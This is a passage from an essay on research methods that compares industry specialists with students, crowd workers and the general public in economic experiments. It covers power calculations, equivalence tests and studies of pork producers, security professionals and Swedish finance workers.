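| 0.07 | 0.05 | 2,950 | 7% |

The last row uses the unrounded value of d, 0.073. All these figures are normal approximations, which treat the standard deviation as known. Exact calculations for a t-test add about one person per group. Careless answers add random variation, which would raise the required numbers further.

Finding out whether crowd workers hold a level of protection for nine days longer isn't important enough to justify recruiting 5,900 people. The observed difference is also a poor basis for planning the next study, because the 95% interval for d runs from about −0.32 to 0.47. If the true value is 0.47, about 70 people per group would be enough to detect it, and if it is zero, there is nothing to detect. Clark and colleagues measured the differences partly to work out how many people a test of disease warnings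 would need, but it makes more sense to decide what size of difference would matter and plan for that.

Small studies sometimes find differences. The clearest one in the game was in how often players paid $1,000 to see their neighbours' protection. The effect size (d), calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, was about 0.46. With 50 people per group, the chance of detecting a true difference of that size was roughly 64%. For disease information at the same price, d was about 0.33, and a study would need about 150 people per group to detect a true difference of that size with 80% power.

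A significant difference in a small study is also likely to be larger than the true difference. With 50 people per group, a difference must reach 0.39 standard deviations to be significant in a t-test. If the true difference were 0.2, any significant result would be about twice that or more. The professionals probably bought more information about their neighbours' protection, but a repeat of the study might well find a smaller difference.

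### Adding crowd workers when specialists are scarce

A researcher who can find only 50 specialists can still detect smaller differences by hiring more crowd workers. With 100 crowd workers, the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.56 to 0.49. With 200 it is 0.44, and with 1,000 it is 0.41. It never falls below 0.40, however many crowd workers take part, because the term 1/50 in the formula stays the same.

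Most of the benefit comes from the first 150 extra crowd workers. The next 800 would cost about $3,200, at about $4 each for a fifteen-minute task on Prolific, and reduce the detectable difference by only 0.04. For a fixed budget, the comparison is most precise with √(c₁/c₂) crowd workers per specialist, where c₁ is the cost of recruiting a specialist and c₂ that of recruiting a crowd worker. For example, if a specialist costs nine times as much as a crowd worker, the best ratio is three crowd workers per specialist.

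A study needs at least 196 specialists to detect a difference of 0.2, however many crowd workers it recruits. That is four times the number who played the farm game, but less than half the number of producers who answered the laboratory's later questionnaire.

### Nineteen thousand decisions by a hundred people

The 100 players in the farm game made 18,716 monthly decisions, or about 187 each. But a cautious player is cautious month after month, so a player's hundredth decision adds little to what the first 99 showed.

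Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey several patients from each doctor's practice. If all the patients in a practice were identical, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one of them. The intraclass correlation expresses how alike they are:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

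Here the "practice" is a player and the "patients" are the player's decisions. An ICC of 0 means that two decisions by the same player are no more alike than decisions by two different players. An ICC of 1 means that each player always does the same thing. The number of decisions then has to be divided by the design effect, for which *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula

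design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of decisions per person.

If the ICC is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 186 × 0.3, or 56.8, and the 18,716 decisions are worth about 330 independent ones. Clark and colleagues did not publish the ICC, but their other figures imply that it is at least about 0.2. The variance between players was about 0.47, and the total variance cannot exceed about 2.24, because protection levels lie between 0 and 3 and average about 1.4. The ICC is the first variance divided by the second, so it is at least 0.47 / 2.24, or about 0.2. The design effect formula is a simplification, because it assumes that any two decisions by a player are equally alike. Decisions in the same round are more alike than decisions in different rounds, since players cannot sell protection back.

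Treating every decision as independent could give an analyst a badly wrong answer. With an ICC of 0.3, it would shrink the standard error of the gap between the groups from 0.137 to 0.018. The difference of nine days' protection would then have a p-value of about 0.006, and the analyst would report that MTurk workers are more cautious than pork professionals. Clark and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing one rating per player.

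Longer games do not solve the problem either. With an ICC of 0.3, data from 100 people can never carry more information than 333 independent decisions. The farm game's data were already equivalent to 330, so doubling the number of rounds would have added almost nothing. Recruiting twice as many players would have doubled the information. A researcher recruiting busy specialists might therefore do better with a five-minute game and more players, as long as the game still includes all the situations of interest.

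### Showing that two groups are alike

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two groups are alike, which a non-significant difference alone does not establish. The method comes from pharmacology, where a company may need to show that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the simplest version. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then uses two tests to check whether the data rule out a true difference below minus the margin and one above plus the margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5%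 error in one direction.

The 90% interval for the difference in protection ratings runs from about −0.18 to 0.28 rating points. Its upper end is about 0.41 standard deviations from zero, so the data support a claim of sameness only for margins wider than that. The study passes with a margin of 0.5 standard deviations (p is about 0.02) but fails with a margin of 0.3 (p is about 0.13). The result at 0.3 is inconclusive, since the groups are neither significantly different nor demonstrably alike. With 50 people per group, the study could not have passed at 0.3, because the 90% interval would have extended 0.33 standard deviations in each direction even if the two averages had been identical.

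For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference is zero, Lakens gives the approximation

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)²/margin² ≈ 17.1/margin²

If the groups do not differ at all, a margin of 0.3 requires about 190 people per group and a margin of 0.2 about 430. These numbers rise quickly if the groups differ slightly. If the true difference were 0.073, as observed in the farm game, a margin of 0.2 would require about 770.

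Economists often skip this step. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) re-examined 876 estimates from 81 articles in five leading journals. The articles had used these estimates to support claims that an effect was absent or negligible. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed equivalence tests with lenient margins, such as 0.2 standard deviations. The farm game's result would also fail, although Clark and colleagues warned that their sample was small.

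The margin is the hardest part to justify. Where neither theory nor practice provides one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This rule is clear, but it gives the smallest study the most lenient margin. Under the formula above, 50 people per group would justify a margin of 0.59, and two groups that differed by half a standard deviation would count as alike. Fitzgerald instead recommends asking independent experts or other interested people what the smallest meaningful effect would be. The farm game allows another option, because the laboratory uses players' choices in a computer model of how disease spreads. Researchers could shift the simulated farmers' protection by different amounts and see how large the shift must be to change the course of an outbreak.

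In *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics*, however, Abadie argues that a non-significant result can be highly informative when the data set is large, as is often the case in economics. With 2,950 people per group, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would extend only 0.05 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference.

### Comparing how two groups respond

Crowd workers can stand in for specialists in a test of a disease warning if the warning has the same effect on both groups. Checking whether it does takes many more participants than measuring the effect.

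Suppose 126 people play a game and half of them receive a warning. The effect of the warning has a standard error of √(1/63 + 1/63), or about 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.5 with 80% power. Now suppose half of the 126 are specialists and half are crowd workers. Each group has only about 31 people with the warning and 31 without, so its own estimate of the effect has a standard error of 0.25. The difference between the two estimates combines both errors:

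√(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.36

This is twice the original standard error. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the researcher needs four times as many people, about 500, to detect a gap of 0.5 between the two effects.

A gap that large would mean, for example, that the warning worked on one group and had no effect on the other. A more plausible gap is half the size of the average effect, and detecting it takes sixteen times the original sample, or about 2,000 people, half of them specialists. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, uses this reasoning. An interaction is an effect that differs between groups. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only about 11% power to detect an interaction half as large.

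Data Colada, a blog about research methods, covers a similar case that starts from an effect in one group. Suppose a study of 100 crowd workers had enough power to detect the effect of a warning, and a researcher suspects that the effect is 70% weaker among specialists. The follow-up study needs 800 people, 400 from each group. In Data Colada's view, many smaller studies seem to succeed because researchers find a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other, and wrongly conclude that the groups respond differently. The two effects may be almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. To find out whether the groups differ, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

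The multipliers of four and sixteen apply when each person sees only one version of the task. In the farm game, everyone played with neighbours' protection both visible and hidden, so researchers can calculate each player's change and compare the average change in the two groups. This removes stable differences between cautious and bold players. If players' ratings in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, comparing changes is about as precise as comparing levels. If the correlation is 0.7, the standard error falls to about 0.11 rating points, and 50 people per group are enough to detect a difference in response of about 0.31. The two groups' responses to hidden protection differed by more than that (0.41), so the existing data would allow a proper test. However, people who see both versions may guess what the researchers are interested in, or carry habits from one to the other.

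### Pooling studies of scarce specialists

If no single team can find enough specialists, several teams can combine their results. Eight studies with 50 specialists and 50 crowd workers each could together detect a difference of 0.2, if the true difference is about the same in all of them. Pooling cannot correct a bias that the studies share. If every team recruits at trade fairs, the combined result will still describe only specialists who take part in experiments at trade fairs.

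In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer collected political science experiments that researchers had run both on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on members of the public or a convenience sample. He compared each treatment effect among elites with the matching effect in the other group. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, give the totals as 162 pairs of treatment effects from 26 studies. The two effects differed significantly in 39 pairs (24%), and in 19 pairs (about 12%) after a correction for the number of tests. Kertzer concluded that the effects do not differ significantly in 88% of cases.

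This is a count of non-significant results, and many of the studies were small. If all 162 gaps were real but the studies had, on average, only 24% power to detect them, the count would be the same. That is plausible, since Guntermann and Lenz cite estimates that average power is 11% in political science and 18% in economics. The same objection applies to Fréchette's finding that professionals and students behaved similarly in nine of 13 studies.

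Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 effects that they did not consider real tests, such as placebo conditions, and combined similar effects from the same study. The share of significant gaps after correction rose from 12% to 23%, mostly because of the combining. They also found that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and 30 on the elites. A treatment that affects neither group will appear to affect both equally. The effects differed in 7% of cases where neither group responded, but in 63% where both did.

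The 63% comes from a small number of cases, and choosing cases because their effects are significant favours overestimates, which can inflate the gaps between groups. In support of Kertzer, several of the most precise studies found gaps close to zero. When Guntermann and Lenz looked only at elite samples of more than 50 people, 26% of the gaps were significant, hardly more than in the full set. They judged that Kertzer's result survived their checks, but that political scientists need more experiments with treatments that have an effect before they can be confident that elites and the public respond alike.

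Kertzer also examined whether differences in opinion come from being part of an elite or from age, education and other demographics. The data were surveys from 1975 to 2018 in which 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered the same questions. Across years, the correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 in the raw data and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjustment for demographics. Much of the apparent gap between leaders and the public was therefore due to demographic differences.

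A later experiment found the same pattern. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez asked 253 US executive staffers and 1,004 members of the public whether they supported tougher sanctions on Russia. Among people given no further information, 68.0% of the staffers and 54.8% of the public did. Telling people that a poll had found 80% support raised these figures by 8.3 percentage points among staffers and 15.6 among the public. The gap in support and the gap in the poll's effect both shrank when Peez compared the staffers with demographically similar members of the public.

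The evidence is weak for Peez's description of the public as far more responsive to the poll than staffers. If half of each sample saw the poll, the 13-point gap in initial support is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a difference. The 7-point gap in response is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 20 points. The study had five times as many staffers as the farm game had pork professionals, but it was still too small to establish a difference in response.

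Clark and colleagues compared the demographics of their two groups and found no evidence that these affected decisions, but with 100 players they could have detected only a strong influence. Researchers who study an industry could therefore choose crowd workers who resemble the specialists in age, sex and education, since crowd workers are plentiful. Any remaining gap in behaviour would then be more likely to reflect experience of the industry.

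We can be much less certain that Kertzer's main result applies to pork producers or traders, but it does suggest that years in a responsible job need not change how people respond to an experiment. In five experiments, Bram likewise found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. But people don't need a politician's experience to favour their own party. Some of Kertzer's experiments also tested psychological biases that researchers already knew affected both elites and the public. When Guntermann and Lenz left those experiments out, the share of significant gaps rose from 23% to 30%.

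Elites and the public can differ sharply when a question depends on knowledge of the job. In one of the experiments, by Rosenzweig, members of the public expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought that, if anything, such support might help. Deciding how much to rely on a neighbour's biosecurity is more like that kind of question than a test of general bias, because producers have seen how their neighbours behave. Producers also bear the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas a civil servant who misjudges a foreign crisis usually does not. The studies of political elites are therefore a useful guide to combining small studies of people who are hard to recruit, but weak evidence that industry specialists will respond as crowd workers do.

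## Security professionals and lay people paying to avoid losses

An information security manager decides how much a company should spend to protect its computers and data. If the spending works, nothing happens, so the best possible outcome is no loss. Economists can therefore represent the decision as a lottery with only losses, which the manager can pay to avoid.

Suppose a lottery has a 5% chance of losing $50 and otherwise costs nothing. The expected loss is the average over many repetitions:

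0.05 × $50 + 0.95 × $0 = $2.50

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to avoid the lottery. Someone who cares only about the average result would pay up to $2.50. At least for this lottery, someone who would pay more is risk averse, and someone who would pay less is risk seeking.

People are often risk seeking when a loss is likely. Schneier, in *How the Human Brain Buys Security*, reports that about 75% of people prefer a coin flip that may lose them $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. But most break-ins are much less likely than losing a coin flip. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between risks, predicts that people overpay to avoid unlikely losses because they give small probabilities too much weight.

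### Professionals and students from one university

Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2015) put questions of this kind to security professionals and students in *Experimental Elicitation of Risk Behaviour amongst Information Security Professionals*. The team published a revised version in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2016, and Mersinas's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Risk Perception and Attitude in Information Security Decision-making*, gives revised results. According to Royal Holloway's *Security Behaviour, Risk Perceptions and Types of Rationality*, a US Department of Homeland Security report on research strategy later cited the team's experiments.

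The 59 professionals in the thesis were taking or had finished a distance-learning master's degree in information security at Royal Holloway, University of London. They had worked in the industry for an average of 9.6 years. The lay group was 58 full-time students from all departments of the same university. They took part online and had no connection with information security, but they were not crowd workers. The 2015 paper calls them the "general population", although a footnote identifies them as students, and the thesis drops the term.

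Everyone received $3 and a bonus of up to $10. A computer randomly picked one of each participant's five choices between pairs of lotteries to determine the bonus. The amounts participants said they would pay to avoid a lottery did not affect their earnings, so only the choices between lotteries were incentivised. Nobody could lose their own money.

### Closer to the expected loss

Participants stated how much they would pay to avoid losses in twelve simple lotteries. Some lotteries had an exact probability and an exact loss of $50. Others had a range for the probability, the loss or both. The table shows average offers from the thesis for the lotteries with exact values and for those with two ranges.

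| Chance of loss | Expected loss | Professionals, exact | Students, exact | Professionals, ranges | Students, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $6.71 | $9.97 | $8.34 | $16.19 |
| 15% | $7.50 | $9.92 | $12.81 | $13.81 | $18.59 |
| 50% | $25.00 | $22.81 | $23.93 | $25.64 | $24.22 |

Both groups overpaid to avoid unlikely losses. For the lottery with an exact 5% chance of loss, the students offered four times the expected loss and the professionals 2.7 times. At 50%, neither group's average differed significantly from the expected loss. Participants also priced three more complicated lotteries. The professionals' average was closer to the expected loss than the students' in thirteen of the fifteen lotteries.

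That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people answered every question and a few very cautious students could raise the average on most of them. The published tests mostly compare each group with the expected loss, not with the other group, but the confidence intervals allow a rough comparison between groups. For the exact 5% lottery, the gap of $3.25 has a p-value of about 0.11 and a Cohen's d of about 0.29. A study would need about 180 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably. The largest gap, $7.85 for the 5% lottery with ranges, has a p-value of about 0.003 and would remain significant after adjusting for twelve tests.

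The result also depends on which participants are included. In the 2015 paper, which analysed 54 professionals and 58 students, the gap for the exact 5% lottery was only 13 cents. The students' average was $7.72 in that paper and $9.97 in the thesis. Across 58 students, that difference totals about $130, so three people who offered nearly $50 each could account for most of it.

### Unknown probabilities

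Security managers rarely know how likely an attack is or exactly what it would cost. The 5% lottery with ranges imitates this with a probability between 0% and 10% of losing between $20 and $80. If every value in each range is equally likely, the expected loss is still $2.50. Someone who would pay extra to avoid the vaguer lottery is ambiguity averse, meaning they prefer known risks to unknown ones.

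Mersinas and colleagues concluded that the professionals were consistently ambiguity averse and the students were not. In the thesis, the professionals offered significantly more for the vaguer lottery at all three probabilities (5%, 15% and 50%), while the students did so only at 5% and 15%. But at those two probabilities the students raised their offers by more than the professionals did, by $6.22 compared with $1.63 at 5% and by $5.78 compared with $3.90 at 15%. At 50%, the professionals added $2.83 and the students $0.29. Averaged over the three probabilities, the students added $4.10 and the professionals $2.79.

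The data therefore do not show that professionals dislike ambiguity more than students do. Data Colada warned against inferring a difference between groups because an effect is significant in one and not in the other.

The students' weak reaction at 50% is not unusual either. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found much less ambiguity aversion for losses than for gains. The size of the reactions is also uncertain, because Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2011) found in *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion* that measures based on willingness to pay overestimate ambiguity aversion.

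### Choices between lotteries

In the part of the experiment that affected pay, participants chose between lotteries with five possible losses each. In one pair, both lotteries had an expected loss of $275, but the worst outcome was $700 in one and $900 in the other. The lottery with the possible $900 loss was chosen by 64% of the professionals and 52% of the students, although people who fixate on the worst case should avoid it. They may have given more weight to the smaller loss among its more likely outcomes.

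The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five pairs. But with fewer than 60 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more.

Participants also stated how much they would pay to avoid three of these lotteries. Many contradicted their own choices by offering more to avoid the lottery they preferred. Depending on the pair and the choice, 32% to 63% of the professionals and 17% to 57% of the students did this, and the difference between the groups was not significant. These contradictions are less serious than they look, because the lotteries were almost equally bad, with expected losses of $86.60, $86.60 and $89.75.

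### Knowing the expected loss and paying something else

The 2015 paper describes professionals as better than students at estimating expected losses, but the researchers asked participants what they would pay, not what they thought the expected loss was. Offers closer to $2.50 could come from better arithmetic or from less fear of losing $50.

A professional may know that the expected loss is $2.50 and still offer $6.71 to avoid it. If the money is the professional's own, this is a preference and not necessarily an error. It is harder to defend in a large company, which can absorb small losses. A company with a hundred separate risks of this kind would lose about $250 on average, but would pay $671 to remove them all at $6.71 each.

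A second experiment suggests that professionals' offers do not reflect risk aversion alone. In *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016) tested 78 current and former students of Royal Holloway's security courses, most of them working professionals, with no lay group for comparison. Participants offered an average of $8.77 to halve the probability of loss in the 5% lottery and $8.56 to avoid the lottery completely, although avoiding it reduces the expected loss by twice as much. Risk aversion cannot explain why they offered about the same amount for both.

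The professionals' answers also varied between the two experiments. To avoid an even chance of losing $50, they offered $22.81 in the first and about $13 in the second. This difference is larger than any gap between professionals and students in the twelve simple lotteries, although both samples of professionals came from the same university's courses. The second experiment also asked about halving the risk, which may have changed what seemed a reasonable amount to offer.

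Framing, or the way a decision is described, also mattered. Mersinas and colleagues gave one group of professionals $30 and a 5% chance of losing $10. A second group started with nothing and had a 95% chance of gaining $10. A third received $10 before each lottery and could lose it. Removing the risk was worth 50 cents on average in all three versions, but the second and third groups offered significantly more to remove it than the first. Offers to reduce the risk without removing it did not differ significantly between versions. The starting amounts differed, so the wording may not be the only cause. The experiment also had no lay group, so it cannot show whether professionals are more or less susceptible to framing than other people.

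Professionals also answered differently when the lottery was presented as a security problem. To protect a $75,000 asset from a threat with a 5% probability, they offered an average of $7,765 to halve the probability and $10,534 to halve the damage, although either would reduce the expected loss by $1,875. They also preferred limiting the damage when the probability was 15%, but not when it was 50%. In the abstract lotteries, they had no significant preference between reducing the probability and reducing the loss.

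The first experiment, which compared professionals with students, gave both groups only abstract lotteries. Mersinas and colleagues chose these so that students would not have to make decisions about unfamiliar problems. But if professional experience affects decisions mainly when the problem looks like work, abstract lotteries will make specialists and lay people appear more alike than they are.

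### Age, numeracy and stakes

The professionals were 39 years old on average and the students 22. Six of the 59 professionals were women, compared with 34 of the 58 students. Either difference could affect how much people pay to avoid a loss, regardless of their experience in security.

The team ran regressions with age, sex, education and other characteristics and found no significant predictors. But the models listed in the 2015 paper do not include whether a person was a professional, so they don't measure how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for demographic differences. In a separate test, Mersinas found that offers for the exact 5% lottery varied significantly with education. In the thesis, Mersinas rejects the idea that this variation just reflects the difference between students and professionals, because education and group did not interact. But education could explain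 part of the gap even without an interaction.

Differences in numeracy could plausibly explain the gap between the groups, but the experiment did not measure numeracy. The professionals had all studied information security, where multiplying a probability by a loss is routine, while the students came from every department. Confusion alone could produce much of the pattern in the table. Suppose a third of the students named a random amount between $0 and $50, averaging $25, and the rest offered exactly the expected loss. The students would then average $10.00, $13.33 and $25.00 on the three exact lotteries, close to the actual $9.97, $12.81 and $23.93. If a fifth of the professionals answered at random, their averages would be $7.00, $11.00 and $25.00, fairly close to the actual $6.71, $9.92 and $22.81.

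Real participants were surely not divided so neatly, but the example shows that people can overpay to avoid unlikely losses without fearing them. An expected loss of $2.50 leaves far more room to pay too much by mistake than too little. The professionals may simply have made fewer mistakes.

The stakes are a less convincing explanation. A bonus of up to $10 probably meant less to the professionals, which should have made them more careless and moved their answers away from the expected loss. A $50 loss, even an imagined one, would hurt most students more, which could explain why they offered more to avoid it. But then they should also have offered clearly more when the loss was most likely, at 50%, where the two groups' offers were almost the same.

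Professionals usually have to justify their spending to superiors, which could make them more cautious at work than in an experiment. The researchers told half of the participants that their choices would go through an additional evaluation, but telling them this had no significant effect. The researchers thought the warning was probably too weak, since people in an online study already expect somebody to look at their answers.

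### Later experiments on paying for security

No later experiment seems to have given the same incentivised security task to both specialists and crowd workers, though there are larger studies of other people. In *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour*, Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues ran an online economic experiment in which 4,800 people in four countries chose insurance and protection against cyberattacks. Participants often bought more protection than is optimal under standard rational choice theory, much as both groups at Royal Holloway overpaid to avoid unlikely losses. The $75,000 asset problem would be easy to give to crowd workers, because it can be explained in two sentences and requires no technical knowledge. Their answers would show whether the preference for limiting damage comes from working in security or from the wording of the problem.

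## Finance professionals and the general working population in Sweden

The security professionals and students at Royal Holloway differed in age, sex and education as well as experience, and the researchers could not separate these influences. A study of Swedish finance professionals was better able to separate them because the national statistics office sent the invitations and supplied official records on every participant. *Economic Preferences and Personality Traits Among Finance Professionals and the General Population* (Holmén, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 finance professionals with 395 people who worked in other industries. On average, the professionals were more willing to take risks, more selfish, less trustworthy and more competitive. Several of these differences shrank or disappeared once the researchers accounted for sex, age, income and education.

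### Who received a letter and who responded

Statistics Sweden posted invitations to people whose official job code was for financial analysts and advisers, traders and fund managers, or brokers. It also wrote to a random sample of the rest of the working population, so the lay participants were not crowd workers. Participants took part online in early 2019 and earned an average of 211 kronor (about $23.50) in 15 minutes, an hourly rate nearly eight times what Prolific recommends.

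The invitations went to a random sample, but the participants were not a random sample because most people did not respond. About 5% of the traders and fund managers responded, as did 6.4% of the other finance professionals. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2020), a companion experiment that recruited through the same invitations, compared respondents with non-respondents. Among workers outside finance, 50% of respondents had spent three or more years at university, compared with 29% of non-respondents. Men were more likely than women to respond, both among finance professionals and among other workers.

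The lay participants were better educated than Swedish workers in general, and so more like the finance professionals. If education affects the behaviour studied, finance professionals may differ more from the whole workforce than they did from the lay participants in the experiment.

The two groups had the same average age, 41, but differed in gender, income and education. Women made up 24.5% of the finance professionals and 41.0% of the other workers. The professionals earned about 711,000 kronor a year before tax, and the others about 397,000. Only 8.1% of the professionals lacked a university degree, compared with 28.1% of the others.

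### Choosing among six lotteries

Participants completed four incentivised tasks, and a random draw determined which one counted for payment. In the first, they picked one of six lotteries, each settled by a coin flip. The simplest menu, in kronor, was:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 80 | 128 | 104 |
| 3 | 64 | 160 | 112 |
| 4 | 48 | 192 | 120 |
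| 5 | 32 | 224 | 128 |
| 6 | 16 | 240 | 128 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff would choose lottery 5 or 6. Both have the same expected value, so only someone who likes risk has a reason to prefer lottery 6. More cautious people choose a lottery higher up the table.

Participants also chose from three variations on this menu. In one, the researchers subtracted 80 kronor from every outcome, so that lottery 5 brought either a gain of 144 kronor or a loss of 48. In another, they added a 1% chance of a large prize but kept the average and the spread almost unchanged. The third made both changes. Everyone received 100 kronor for taking part, which was more than anyone could lose.

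The professionals chose riskier lotteries from all four menus, and these differences remained significant after adjustment for demographics. Holmén and colleagues express each difference as a correlation between working in finance and the outcome. With groups of this size, the standardised difference, d, is roughly twice the correlation. For risk-taking, the correlation was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), so d was about 0.24. The study had 80% power to detect a d of 0.21, while the farm game had the same power to detect a d of 0.56.

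The possibility of a loss changed the two groups' choices by similar amounts, so the groups differed in level but not detectably in treatment effect. Haigh and List had found that Chicago traders were more averse to short-term losses than students. Holmén and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's small sample of 54 traders or its different task could explain the disagreement. The small chance of a large prize also affected both groups similarly, except that professionals found it slightly more attractive when losses were possible (correlation 0.08, interval 0.005 to 0.155).

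The groups differed much more in how they rated their own risk-taking. In the companion experiment, Holzmeister and colleagues asked 408 finance professionals and 550 other workers to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. The professionals averaged 6.1 and the other workers 4.3, a d of about 0.8, which is more than three times the difference in paid lottery choices. Professionals may overestimate their willingness to take risks. But a single choice among six lotteries is also a crude measure, random variation in such choices makes d smaller, and real financial risks involve much more than 240 kronor.

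### Dividing money, returning trust and reporting dice

The second task consisted of ten choices between an equal and an unequal division of money. The equal division gave the participant and a stranger 100 kronor each. The stranger received 160 kronor in five of the unequal divisions and 40 kronor in the other five. The participant's share ranged from 60 to 140 kronor.

A selfish participant takes the larger sum for themselves. Someone who rejects 120 kronor because the stranger would get 160 gives up 20 kronor to avoid falling behind. Someone who rejects 120 kronor because the stranger would get only 40 gives up 20 kronor to avoid being ahead. People who do both are averse to inequality.

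Holmén and colleagues classed 36.6% of the professionals and 26.8% of the other workers as selfish. They classed 10.1% of the professionals and 17.5% of the other workers as averse to inequality. Each difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. The shares of altruists were similar, at 15.4% of the professionals and 13.2% of the other workers.

The professionals were not meaner in every respect. When the stranger was ahead, they were on average slightly more favourable to the stranger than other workers, though this difference vanished after adjustment. When the participant was ahead, the researchers found no difference in generosity between the two groups. In the companion experiment, professionals said they would give about 850 kronor of an unexpected 10,000 to charity, and other workers about 790.

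The third task was a trust game. The first player had 100 kronor and could send some of it to a second player, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. Second players stated in advance what they would return for each amount they might receive. All the professionals and 90 of the other workers played second, and the remaining 305 workers played first.

The professionals returned less than the lay participants at every amount, and adjusting for demographics hardly changed the gap. The size of the gap is less certain than that of the other results because the comparison included only 90 lay participants. Differences in wealth are unlikely to explain the gap, because a few kronor matter less to someone on a high salary, so professionals should have found it easier to be generous.

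First players did not seem to expect this. They knew whether the second player worked in finance, but they sent an average of 66.2% of their money to finance professionals and 69.3% to others, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.40).

In the fourth task, participants rolled three simulated dice and reported the total. They earned 10 kronor for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying, but the researchers could see the true rolls. Of the professionals, 94.6% reported honestly, as did 90.6% of the other workers. Both groups over-reported by about a tenth of a point on average, and the interval for the correlation (−0.06 to 0.09) is narrow enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations.

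That result is weak evidence about honesty at work, because almost nobody cheated. The invitation came from a government office, and participants knew that the office would link their answers to official records. The task also did not remind bankers of their profession, whereas some other experiments on cheating have done so.

### Gaps that composition can produce

After the tasks, participants answered unpaid questions about their personality. The professionals scored higher on all three socially undesirable traits measured by a twelve-question test. One of these traits is psychopathy, which here means a tendency to be callous, not a medical diagnosis. The professionals also described themselves as more competitive.

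| Trait | Raw correlation (95% interval) | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.27) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.18) |
| Psychopathy | 0.18 (0.11 to 0.26) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| Machiavellianism | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.18) | about zero |
| Narcissism | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.17) | about zero |

The adjusted figures come from a regression, which estimates how much finance professionals differ from other workers of the same sex, age, income and education. Without this adjustment, a difference between men and women could look like a difference between industries.

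Suppose that men in every industry choose lottery 4 and women choose lottery 3. If 75% of finance professionals are men, their average choice is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75. If 59% of other workers are men, their average is 0.59 × 4 + 0.41 × 3 = 3.59. The professionals appear to take more risk, but the difference of 0.16 arises only because a larger share of them are men.

The percentages in this example are close to the real ones. The shortage of women can explain little on its own, because only about a sixth of any difference between men and women carries over into the gap between the groups. Adjustment reduced the difference in competitiveness by roughly 0.17 standard deviations. For the gender imbalance to account for all of that, men would have to be a full standard deviation more competitive than women. In an article for LSE Business Review, Holmén, Holzmeister and colleagues attribute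 part of the differences to finance professionals being mostly male and better educated. Income probably explains much of the reduction too, since the professionals earned almost twice as much.

Adjusting for income is questionable, however, because income may result from the trait being compared. If competitive people earn more in every industry, a worker outside finance who earns as much as a fund manager is probably unusually competitive. Comparing these two people would understate the difference between their industries. Holmén and colleagues acknowledge that income and education probably depend on people's preferences.

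The regression may also have left out important differences in financial knowledge and numeracy. In the companion experiment, the professionals correctly answered an average of 5.4 of six finance questions, compared with 4.3 for the other workers, and 5.3 of eight numeracy questions, compared with 4.4. Some of the remaining difference in lottery choices could therefore come from professionals noticing that riskier lotteries pay more on average.

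A more basic objection is that adjustment removes the effect of who works in the profession, which is part of the reason it behaves as it does. Holmén and colleagues point out that the industry itself helps to shape the social make-up of its workforce. A regulator who wants to know how much risk Swedish fund managers take should use the raw difference, because the regulator has to deal with the fund managers who exist, most of whom are well-paid graduates and men.

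The adjusted difference is more useful to a researcher who wants to replace finance professionals with lay participants and can choose whom to recruit, because it gives a rough idea of how wrong the results would be with well-paid graduates from other industries. Such matching would hardly narrow the gap in trustworthiness, but it might remove almost all of the gap in narcissism.

### Selection and learned norms

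After adjustment, only the differences in risk-taking, trustworthiness, competitiveness and psychopathy remained significant. Finance firms may prefer to hire people who differ in these ways, or such people may be more likely to apply. Working in finance may also change people as they pick up their colleagues' norms.

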